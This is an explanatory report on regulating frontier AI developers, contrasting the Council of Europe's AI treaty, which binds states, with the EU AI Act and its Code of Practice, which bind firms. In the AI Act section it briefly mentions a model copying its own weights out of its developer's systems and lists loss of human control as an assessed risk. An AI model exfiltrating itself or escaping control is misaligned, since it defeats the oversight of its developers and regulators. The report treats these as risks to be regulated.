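# Treaties on states and product law on firms as ways to regulate frontier AI

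## What is the difference between binding a state and binding a firm?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can afford to train them, and these are called frontier developers. Governments can regulate these companies in two ways. States can agree on a treaty in which they promise one another to act on AI, and each then regulates the companies under its own law. Or a legislature can impose duties directly on the companies as a condition of selling in its market.

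The leading example of a treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of European states and is separate from the European Union. The leading example of a market rule is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which applies directly to companies that supply or use AI in the EU. Lawyers call both binding, but the Convention binds the states that join it, while the AI Act binds firms. A developer's obligations, and who can enforce them, therefore depend on which kind of law is involved.

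### How a treaty binds

Most of the rules on treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states agreed in 1969 and which took effect in 1980. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the official British text in 1980. Negotiators first settle a treaty's wording, and states then sign it. With most large modern treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes signature as a way of authenticating the text and showing willingness to continue. In the meantime, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

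A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, which in international law means that its government tells the other states it consents to be bound. The government usually does this by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's official copy. Many constitutions require a vote in parliament first, and in everyday speech "ratification" often means that vote.

A treaty may have no effect even after a state ratifies it, because it enters into force only on the terms in its own text, commonly after a set number of ratifications. Some treaties never reach that number. The United Nations' 1986 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* needs thirty-five states, and in July 2025 the UN still listed it as not in force. The Convention on AI was not in force either in October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework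 Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatures, one ratification (the EU's) and no date of entry into force. A state, or the EU, becomes a Party to a treaty only when it has ratified and the treaty is in force for it.

From that point, the Vienna Convention requires a Party to perform the treaty in good faith and bars it from using its own domestic law as an excuse. If its parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute, the state is in breach. A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, which is why a commentary on *Article 36* of the UN Watercourses Convention compares a treaty to a contract.

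A company cannot be a party to a treaty, even one about its own conduct. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states. Only a state's head of state, head of government, foreign minister, certain diplomats and others it authorises can act for it.

The law that applies to the company is the implementing law, the domestic law by which a state carries out its treaty duty. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explains how this works for the Covenant in *General Comment No. 31* (2004). The Covenant's duties bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect", meaning that one private party cannot invoke them as international law against another. When a state ratifies the Covenant, it must change any domestic law or practice that falls short of it.

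In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law, and the Committee thinks that rights may get better protection there. So although a treaty normally creates no duty that a regulator can enforce against a company, there may be exceptions in these countries. But even there, a clause telling states to take appropriate measures gives an inspector very little to enforce, because it names no act that the company must perform and sets no fine if the company fails.

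### A sacked engineer

A dispute over office messages shows how this works. Bogdan Bărbulescu was an engineer in charge of sales at a private company in Romania. At the company's request, he opened a Yahoo Messenger account to answer clients. In July 2007 the company recorded about a week of his messages and confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to and from his family. It sacked him on 1 August. After the Romanian courts sided with the company twice, he complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that protects private life and correspondence.

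The defendant there was Romania. The company had read the messages, but it was not a party to the treaty, so the judges asked whether the Romanian courts had protected Bărbulescu from the company. In January 2016 a chamber decided by six votes to one that they had, but in September 2017 a larger panel decided by eleven to six that they had not, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand, what specific reasons it had for the monitoring, or whether something less intrusive would have been enough. The judgment came ten years after the sacking and required nothing of the company. The judges awarded Bărbulescu no damages for distress because they considered the finding against Romania sufficient.

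Two panels of the same court reached opposite results on the same facts, which suggests that the "fair balance" test leaves judges a lot of room. The judgment affects other employers only through what Romania does in response, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises whether Romania complies.

Lawyers call the duty that Romania breached a positive obligation, or a duty to protect. The UN Human Rights Committee describes the same duty under the Covenant, saying that a state can violate a right by permitting private harm or by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. Due diligence is a standard of effort, so a state with a sensible law and a working inspectorate may have done its duty even if a company hurts someone. The company's act counts as the state's own only in narrow circumstances, such as when the company was following the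 state's instructions.

The European Convention on Human Rights and the Covenant are both rights-based treaties. They protect a person's interests, such as privacy, against interference by the state, and oblige the state to protect those interests against everyone else, largely by means of its own choosing. Other treaties regulate an activity or a substance, such as a class of weapon or a chemical that destroys the ozone layer. Their Parties promise to ban, cap or license it, whether or not anyone can identify a victim. A treaty on chemicals also binds states, so it still needs implementing law. But it leaves them less to decide, because the negotiators have already specified the act and often the quantity.

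For AI, this matters most early in a model's life. If an automated system unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person can point to a right. It is much harder to say whose right a company infringes by starting a large training run, though a state's duty to prevent harm gives some basis for regulating the run. A treaty on the activity itself could simply cover training runs above a certain size.

### How product-safety law binds

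Product-safety law sets rules that a product must meet before anyone may sell it, and regulators check compliance. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a British accountancy body's note on European Commission guidance, lists machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys and drones among the many ordinary goods covered in the EU.

Toys are a convenient example because the EU is replacing a directive on them with a regulation. The current law is a 2009 directive, a type of EU law that tells member states what result to reach and leaves them to write it into national statutes. Its successor, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), applies from 1 August 2030. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies to companies without being rewritten into national law. The legislators explain in the preamble that toy requirements need to be uniform and should not allow "divergent implementation by Member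 States". Such divergence is a common complaint about laws that place a duty on states first and firms second, and the EU responded to it by choosing a regulation for toys.

The new toy rules start to apply when a toy is *placed on the market*, which means first supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A prototype on the designer's bench has not been placed on the market. A company can also show a non-compliant toy at a trade fair if a sign makes clear that the toy does not comply and will not be available until it does.

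The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes the toy, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name. A brand that leaves all the work to a factory abroad is therefore still the manufacturer. The corresponding company under the AI Act is the "provider". Importers and distributors also have duties.

A toy must not endanger anyone's health or safety when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, and the law adds specific requirements on matters such as chemicals, flammability and electrical parts. Before the first sale, the manufacturer must compile a technical file, assess the toy against the requirements and attach the CE mark, which is its own declaration that the toy conforms. According to the European Commission's *Toy safety* page, a manufacturer can show compliance through self-verification against European standards or a check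 by an independent body. Often no outsider has examined the toy before it goes on sale. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe that a toy is dangerous, it must tell the authorities and consumers at once, and it must repair, withdraw or recall any toy that breaks the rules.

The manufacturer's duty begins only when the toy goes on the market, but it then covers the toy's design. The manufacturer must keep the technical file for ten years, so an inspector can ask in the third year about a choice the designers made before the first toy shipped.

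Each European Union member state has a market surveillance authority that enforces product law on firms. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires these authorities to be able, at minimum, to demand documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, and buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. An authority can order a company to correct a problem and, if the company does not, ban the product or have it recalled. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order. Once one authority finds a product non-compliant, authorities in the other member states presume that it is non-compliant there too, unless their own investigation finds otherwise.

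The EU leaves fines to its member states, requiring only that the fines be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" (penalties article, reproduced in EdLaw's *Repeal of Directive 2009/48/EC, transition, application dates*). For a large manufacturer, losing the market is probably a bigger threat than a fine.

Binding firms does not guarantee safe toys. The European Commission's evaluation of the 2009 Toy Safety Directive judged it generally effective but found that many non-compliant and unsafe toys were still on the market. A duty on the firm removes the need to get a state to legislate, but someone still has to check that the firm complies.

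Product liability law is different from product-safety law. For example, strong magnets in a toy can perforate a child's intestine if swallowed. Under product-safety law, an authority can order the toy off the shelves before any child has swallowed a magnet. It can even act on faulty paperwork, because failure to conform is enough. Liability law applies after the injury, when the family sues and a court decides whether the company owes compensation. The prospect of paying may well make a company careful, but that depends on the company expecting that victims will be able to prove what caused the harm and that it will still have the money when they do.

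### The six decisions

Whether a rule starts from a state's promise or from a sale, what counts in the end is whether it changes what a developer decides. Six decisions matter most:

1. Whether to train a model, and at what scale. A company considers a run with ten times the computing power of its last one and has to reserve the data centre months ahead.
2. The data, objectives and security of training. Its staff choose whether to strip out texts on how to make pathogens, which behaviour to reward, and who can get at the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy.
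3. What to test, and which results stop the work. The company checks whether the model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, and settles beforehand (or doesn't) what score would halt the project.
4. Internal use before release. Engineers let the model write and run code on the company's own systems for weeks before any customer sees it.
5. Whether, where and in what form to release. The company can sell access through an online service, publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep the model out of one region altogether.
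6. Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal. Staff notice that customers are using the model to break into computers, and the company must decide whom to tell and whether to cut off access. It cannot recall weights that strangers have already downloaded, whereas a toymaker can at least ask for the toys back.

The first four usually come before any customer has the model, when a toy would still be in design. The following sections test both routes against all six.

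## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require, and does it reach private developers?

Under Article 1, the Convention aims to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The accompanying Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives eight examples of the activities the treaty is meant to cover. They begin well before a sale, with planning and design, and run through data collection, model building, testing and release to operation and retirement. The list covers all six of a frontier developer's decisions. However, each government mostly decides for itself what, if anything, to ask of the developer.

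The treaty's articles are short, so interpreting them depends heavily on the Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe does not regard as an authoritative interpretation. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless uses the report as a legitimate aid under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the negotiators settled it at the same time as the treaty.

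### What governments promise

The basic duty, in Article 1(2), is for each Party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures to give effect to the rest of the treaty. The Explanatory Report confirms that maintaining existing measures can be as sufficient as adopting new ones, so a government that thinks its current laws are good enough can keep them and pass nothing new. Measures can include statutes, official guidance, court decisions and industry agreements that help companies regulate themselves. They should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe, and each government judges the likelihood and severity itself.

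The Convention is meant to make existing human rights, and states' existing human-rights obligations, work when software is involved, without creating new ones. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because of her sex, she has the same protection against discrimination as if a clerk had refused her, but she may not know that software made the decision or how. Article 14 therefore requires Parties to have measures for documenting relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and for letting people get enough of it to contest a decision and complain to an authority.

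Chapter III of the treaty sets out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general so that governments could apply them in very different settings. A Party must have measures "to ensure" accountability for harm, but it only has to take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability, the principle closest to the security of a frontier model. Those measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. The drafters write that developers should treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life, but a government could probably satisfy the reliability article by endorsing a technical standard that no company has to follow.

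Article 16, on risk management, asks for more. Each Party must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures have to:

- take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how likely the harm is;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake;
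- apply repeatedly over the system's life, with monitoring and documentation;
- require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant modification.

The negotiators tightened this list late in the process. The Committee of Ministers' *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces the March 2024 version, in which the measures "should" do these things. The final text drops "should", so the "shall" at the start of the sentence applies to the whole list. However, it still requires testing only "where appropriate", and each Party judges when that is.

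Article 16 does not oblige a government to make developers assess anything, though a government could cite it in support of a good law on frontier models, such as one requiring developers to run dangerous-capability tests before release. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party may carry out the assessment at the regulatory level, by sorting AI systems into risk classes, at the operational level, by assigning it to those who build and run the systems, or at both. A state that worked only at the regulatory level would have a risk framework in which developers had no part.

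The reference to intended use also fits frontier models badly. A tool that ranks job applicants has an obvious use to assess, but a general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. The Convention does not address this difficulty. It regulates "AI systems", using a definition taken from the OECD. A chatbot built on a frontier model meets that definition, so the general duties cover it, but the treaty has no category for the underlying model and no threshold of computing power. A mapping of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, published in August 2026, likewise found no duty in the Convention specific to general-purpose models.

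Article 16(4) of the Convention also requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Party then decides whether to ban those uses or take a milder measure, and a government that makes the assessment but bans nothing has still complied. The drafters advise governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check first whether the risk can be reduced, and to review any ban so that it can be lifted later. Because the article concerns uses, it gives no direct basis for stopping a training run, but the Convention does not prevent a state from doing so under its own law, and Article 22 expressly leaves Parties free to give wider protection.

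### Contractors and everyone else

Article 3 determines how far these duties extend to the private sector. Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the Convention to what public authorities do with AI, and to what private actors do "on their behalf". If a tax office hires a frontier developer to run a system that decides which refunds to hold back, the state must apply all the principles, and the article on risk management, to that work. It would normally do so through the contract or its procurement rules, which would bind the developer.

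Stoyanova traces this clause to the general rules on when a company's act counts as the state's own, which cover delegated public authority and work done on the state's instructions. She notes that the meaning of "on behalf" is disputable. The drafters mention contracts, public procurement and the private provision of public services, which suggests a broad reading. But if a developer trains a model for general sale and a ministry subscribes a year later, it is hard to argue that the company trained the model on the ministry's behalf. Article 3(1)(a) would cover the ministry's use of the model, but probably not the earlier decisions on training and release.

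Those decisions fall under Article 3(1)(b), which covers all other private activity. Here a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so when it signs or ratifies. It can apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI, including Article 16, to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

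The second option gives Parties a lot of freedom. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or voluntary measures. A government could therefore collect safety pledges from developers and present them as its way of carrying out the treaty. Under the report, however, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, and a Party may not use the clause to cut back its other human-rights obligations. Members of the Council of Europe, for example, would still owe people the protection that Romania failed to give Bogdan Bărbulescu.

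It is unclear how much stricter the first option is. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because the drafters allow a range of measures under the whole clause. Even a state that applies Article 16 to private companies has only promised to "adopt or maintain" measures. The main advantage of the first option may be that it gives other governments a list against which to compare the state's conduct. The drafters expect states that choose the second option to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

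### How companies dropped out of the text

The Council of Europe's governments set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and it reported in December 2020. One option in its study was a framework convention, a type of treaty that states broad principles and leaves much of the detail to its Parties. The study gave three reasons for this option: detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

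A second committee then negotiated the text. It released a "Zero Draft" in June 2022 and a revised version in February 2023. Stoyanova compared these with later drafts. Both early drafts defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user", and covered the design, development and application of AI systems by public and private actors. They also defined an "AI subject", a person affected by a system, who would have had specific rights, including rights to human review and to know when they were dealing with a machine. The Zero Draft had three tiers of measures for different levels of risk, with outright bans at the top, but the committee dropped the tiers in the revised draft.

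The committee's next draft, published in July 2023, removed the three definitions and with them the direct coverage of private actors. It also removed most of the specific rights, but kept the right to know that one is dealing with a machine and the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead. In the final treaty, the right to know became a duty on each Party to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, as appropriate for the context.

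Outsiders cannot establish who asked for these changes. When Stoyanova requested the negotiating records, the committee's secretariat replied in April 2025 that they were not public, including the states' positions. Such confidentiality is normal in the Council of Europe, whose governments rejected a proposal to publish negotiating records in the 1960s. Civil-society groups complained that the participation of non-member states such as the United States had weakened the safeguards and led to the groups' exclusion from the drafting. Stoyanova reports this complaint but cautions that any one state's influence is difficult to document.

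The convention's scope was still changing at the end of the negotiations. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of parliament, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complained that a drafting group open only to potential Parties had settled some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the last stage. She said the full committee, where she and the civil-society observers sat, then had no time to analyse them properly.

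If the negotiators loosened the text to attract more countries, they did get wider participation in return. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, including Canada, Japan and the United States, which have all signed. A treaty with the 2022 wording might have bound companies more firmly but in fewer countries, perhaps without the United States, which matters most for frontier AI. Signing has required little of these states so far, however, and they still have to be persuaded to ratify.

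### Are looser duties weaker?

In the draft opinion that Ævarsdóttir prepared in April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee called the Convention's separate treatment of private companies a "significant loophole", since private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It also objected that nobody could predict a state's obligations until that state had made its declaration. The committee called on all Council of Europe members to declare that the Convention's principles and obligations apply in full to private actors. For states outside the organisation that chose otherwise, it relied on reporting and peer pressure.

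The committee also proposed amendments. One would have replaced the duty to assess the need for bans with a duty to create a mechanism for imposing them. Another would have added an article protecting whistleblowers. That could have mattered a good deal to employees of frontier developers, who may be the only people able to see what happens before release. Neither amendment is in the final treaty, though the drafters mention protection for internal whistleblowers in the Explanatory Report as one option "in some cases".

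Stoyanova accepts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, but she rejects the idea that abstract duties must be weaker. Her main comparison is with the AI Act's "high-risk" category, to which many of that law's requirements apply. The Act lists sensitive areas, such as asylum, but a system used in one of them is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A supplier of software that summarises asylum files might therefore argue that the official makes the decision and the software merely prepares it. The Act does not specify how strong the causal link between the software and the risk must be. The Convention has no such classification, so in Stoyanova's view it avoids disputes over which systems belong in which class.

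Her second reason for optimism is that the principles could shape human-rights law. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. If it used the AI convention to decide what a state must do about AI, its judgments could give the vague wording a more definite meaning.

The first argument is only partly convincing. The Convention has thresholds too. It covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and its duties on remedies and procedural safeguards apply only where the effect on rights is significant. The drafters leave each Party to decide whether a system meets that test. The dispute over the asylum software could therefore still arise, but a government would settle it while writing its own rules. Stoyanova's comparison also concerns software in particular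 sensitive settings, and the AI Act regulates general-purpose models under separate provisions. For a frontier developer, it matters more that a regulator can enforce an AI Act duty directly, even though the Act has exceptions, while Article 16 needs an implementing law first.

The second argument seems stronger, though it describes a slow process. Bărbulescu waited ten years for a judgment about a week of messages. A court also needs someone whose rights a state has failed to protect, and by the time a frontier model has harmed that person, the developer has usually already decided how to train, test and release it. Stoyanova herself doubts that the treaty has created the specific human-rights obligations on AI that its planners intended.

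### Who has joined

The Convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and so far has only the EU's. The Council of Europe received that ratification at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures, the latest from Albania in June. No further ratification has appeared in news coverage since October.

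None of the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty by October 2026, and France had not signed it. Some trade publications have nevertheless reported that the treaty is already law. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that all three countries had ratified it, that it had met the threshold for entry into force, and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025.

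The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not one. At least four more ratifications are therefore needed, including three from member states. France, Germany and the other EU countries also belong to the Council of Europe, so they could supply the three, but they seem unlikely to. None of them has signed, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) gives a reason why they may not need to. Only the EU can conclude an agreement that might affect its common rules, and the Commission argued that the AI Act already largely covers the Convention's subject. The likelier candidates are the fifteen signatories that belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

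The EU took about twenty months to ratify the convention after signing it. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU already had a more detailed law, the AI Act, so the convention appealed mostly for its effect in other countries. The European Commission described it as a way to promote trustworthy AI in countries where the AI Act does not apply.

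Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had made declarations about private companies by October 2026. The other eighteen signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, can wait until they ratify to make theirs.

### One duty in four places

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model and plans to start selling it, and that it works and sells in only one jurisdiction. Under Article 16, a Party should have measures for assessing the model's risks and, where appropriate, should require testing before first use. Whether the company has to assess anything depends on the jurisdiction.

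When Norway signed the Convention, it declared that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to private actors. This is the fullest commitment the Convention allows, but it names no statute. Norway has not ratified the Convention, so the Convention does not yet require it to carry out that commitment. Even after ratification, a company's duties would normally have to come from an implementing law. That law would probably come from the EU, because Norway takes part in the EU's internal market. The Convention is intended to let countries in Norway's position apply EU rules in their dealings with EU members. If Norway adopts the AI Act, the Act will specify what the company must assess, and a Norwegian authority could point to a specific breach. Without the AI Act or a similar law, the company could carry on as before.

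Ukraine declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for private companies but has not named them. The declaration leaves little for a court to apply directly to companies, even though Ukraine's constitution makes treaties ratified by parliament part of national law. Ukraine would owe the other Parties some action on risks from private companies, but that action could be guidance or a voluntary code. A company would have to assess its model only if Ukraine chose a binding rule or another Ukrainian law already required it.

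In the EU, the AI Act binds the company directly, and would do so even if the EU had never signed the Convention. The EU declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" that Act, and the European Commission intends no separate law. So the Convention adds nothing to the company's present duties, though it might add to the EU's. Once the treaty is in force, the EU would still owe the other Parties the kind of measures Article 16 describes, even if its legislature wanted to repeal its rules on risk assessment. Because that article allows so much freedom, this duty would probably prevent little beyond outright abolition of those rules.

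The United States signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has neither ratified it nor made a declaration. It has at most a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the company has no duty under the Convention. The company must assess its model only if American law, a contract or its own policy requires it. Ratification would not necessarily change this, because the government could make the same choice as Ukraine and rely on voluntary commitments from developers as its appropriate measure.

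## What does the EU AI Act require of the developer of a frontier model?

The AI Act requires a company that supplies a frontier model in the EU to document the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But the company does not need permission to train or release the model, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk. Most of the leading American developers have signed a code of practice under which each company sets its own risk limit and explains it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

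### From toys to general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a form of product-safety law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the European Parliament later worked fundamental rights into that structure against pressure from the Commission. The Act's rules for high-risk systems still look much like the rules for toys. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet a list of requirements, assess the software against them and attach a CE mark before the first sale. These duties have not started yet, as an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in other regulated products.

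This method depends on knowing what a product is for. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and it had no single purpose to assess. The legislators responded with a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, on general-purpose AI models. Here, a model is the trained network, and an AI system is a finished product that contains one, such as a chatbot with an interface.

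The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models places continuing duties on the provider, with no CE mark or conformity check before the first sale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date the start of a model's lifecycle to the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and treat every later version by the same company as the same model. A developer that keeps fine-tuning a model for a year after release therefore has no new product to certify, but it must keep the documents and the risk assessment up to date. It is less clear how far the duties bind a company that has not yet released anything.

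Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The model's actual abilities matter more than this threshold, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

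### What every provider owes

Four duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it and the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
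- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Of the four duties, only the copyright duty restricts what goes into the model, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still train on papers about growing dangerous viruses. The duties mainly give outsiders information. This has some value for safety, because a regulator that suspects a problem can ask for the record of how the company trained and tested the model.

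Providers that publish their models' weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the Act's highest category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the models.

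### The 10^25 threshold

A model belongs in the highest category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that before training, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission must change the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, but had not done so as of July 2026. According to Chun and colleagues, the figure was reportedly a compromise between negotiators who wanted 10^24 and others who wanted 10^26, so it is probably better read as a bargain than as an estimate of where danger begins.

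Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and the company expects to use 40% of that on average. The guidelines give a formula for the total:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the share of that speed in use and L the length of the run in seconds. The chips perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 1.7 × 10^24 a day. The run passes the 10^25 threshold after 5.8 days and ends near 1.6 × 10^26, more than fifteen times the threshold.

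Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts, and the two weeks begin with that estimate. If a company makes the estimate on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, it must notify by 15 March. If it waits until 31 March to make the estimate, the deadline is 14 April, when the run has already used more than 2 × 10^25 operations.

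The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. An error of up to 30% is acceptable, but even a figure 30% lower would put this company at about eleven times the threshold. The notification does not start an approval procedure, and training can begin the next day.

The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data as well as the main run, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing power for all 100. The company can leave out testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. This last exclusion could matter a good deal, because distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability. But the Commission's broad notion of a single model might cover a developer's distilled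 versions of its own model, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A company above the threshold can argue that its model should not be in the category. It must supply the evidence, such as forecast benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks to manage. The argument should get easier to make for models just over 10^25 as the most advanced models improve, but it is unlikely to work for a model that is among the best of its time.

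### Four duties for the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission counts serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

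These duties are much more specific than anything in the Convention, but they still lack detail. Article 55 requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify which ones, how often, or what result should stop a release. It also requires the developer to mitigate risks but doesn't set a level to which they must be reduced.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, and following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof. Once a harmonised European standard exists, companies that follow it will have a firmer legal presumption of compliance.

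The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It first requires each company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who inside the company is responsible, and when during development it will run lighter tests. The company can schedule these tests by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If the company in the example notifies on 15 March, it has until 12 April, eleven days after training starts. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

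The framework must also define risk tiers, which are levels, expressed mainly as things the model can do, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. For biological weapons, a model that can summarise textbooks might fall in a lower tier, and one that can guide an untrained person through a laboratory procedure in a higher tier. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and give its assumptions. It must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but it can answer that they don't.

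Before release, the company carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory must consider four particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. The analysis combines tests of the model with other information, such as reviews of the training data for signs of tampering, records of past incidents and forecasts of how the technology will develop.

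Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A company does not need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for twenty working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies may use this second exception fairly often, since the European Commission accepts that the field of external evaluators is still developing and says it will take this into account in enforcement.

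The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make it unacceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to fifteen business days late if it sends an interim version first. The company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

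After release, the Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods for a first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
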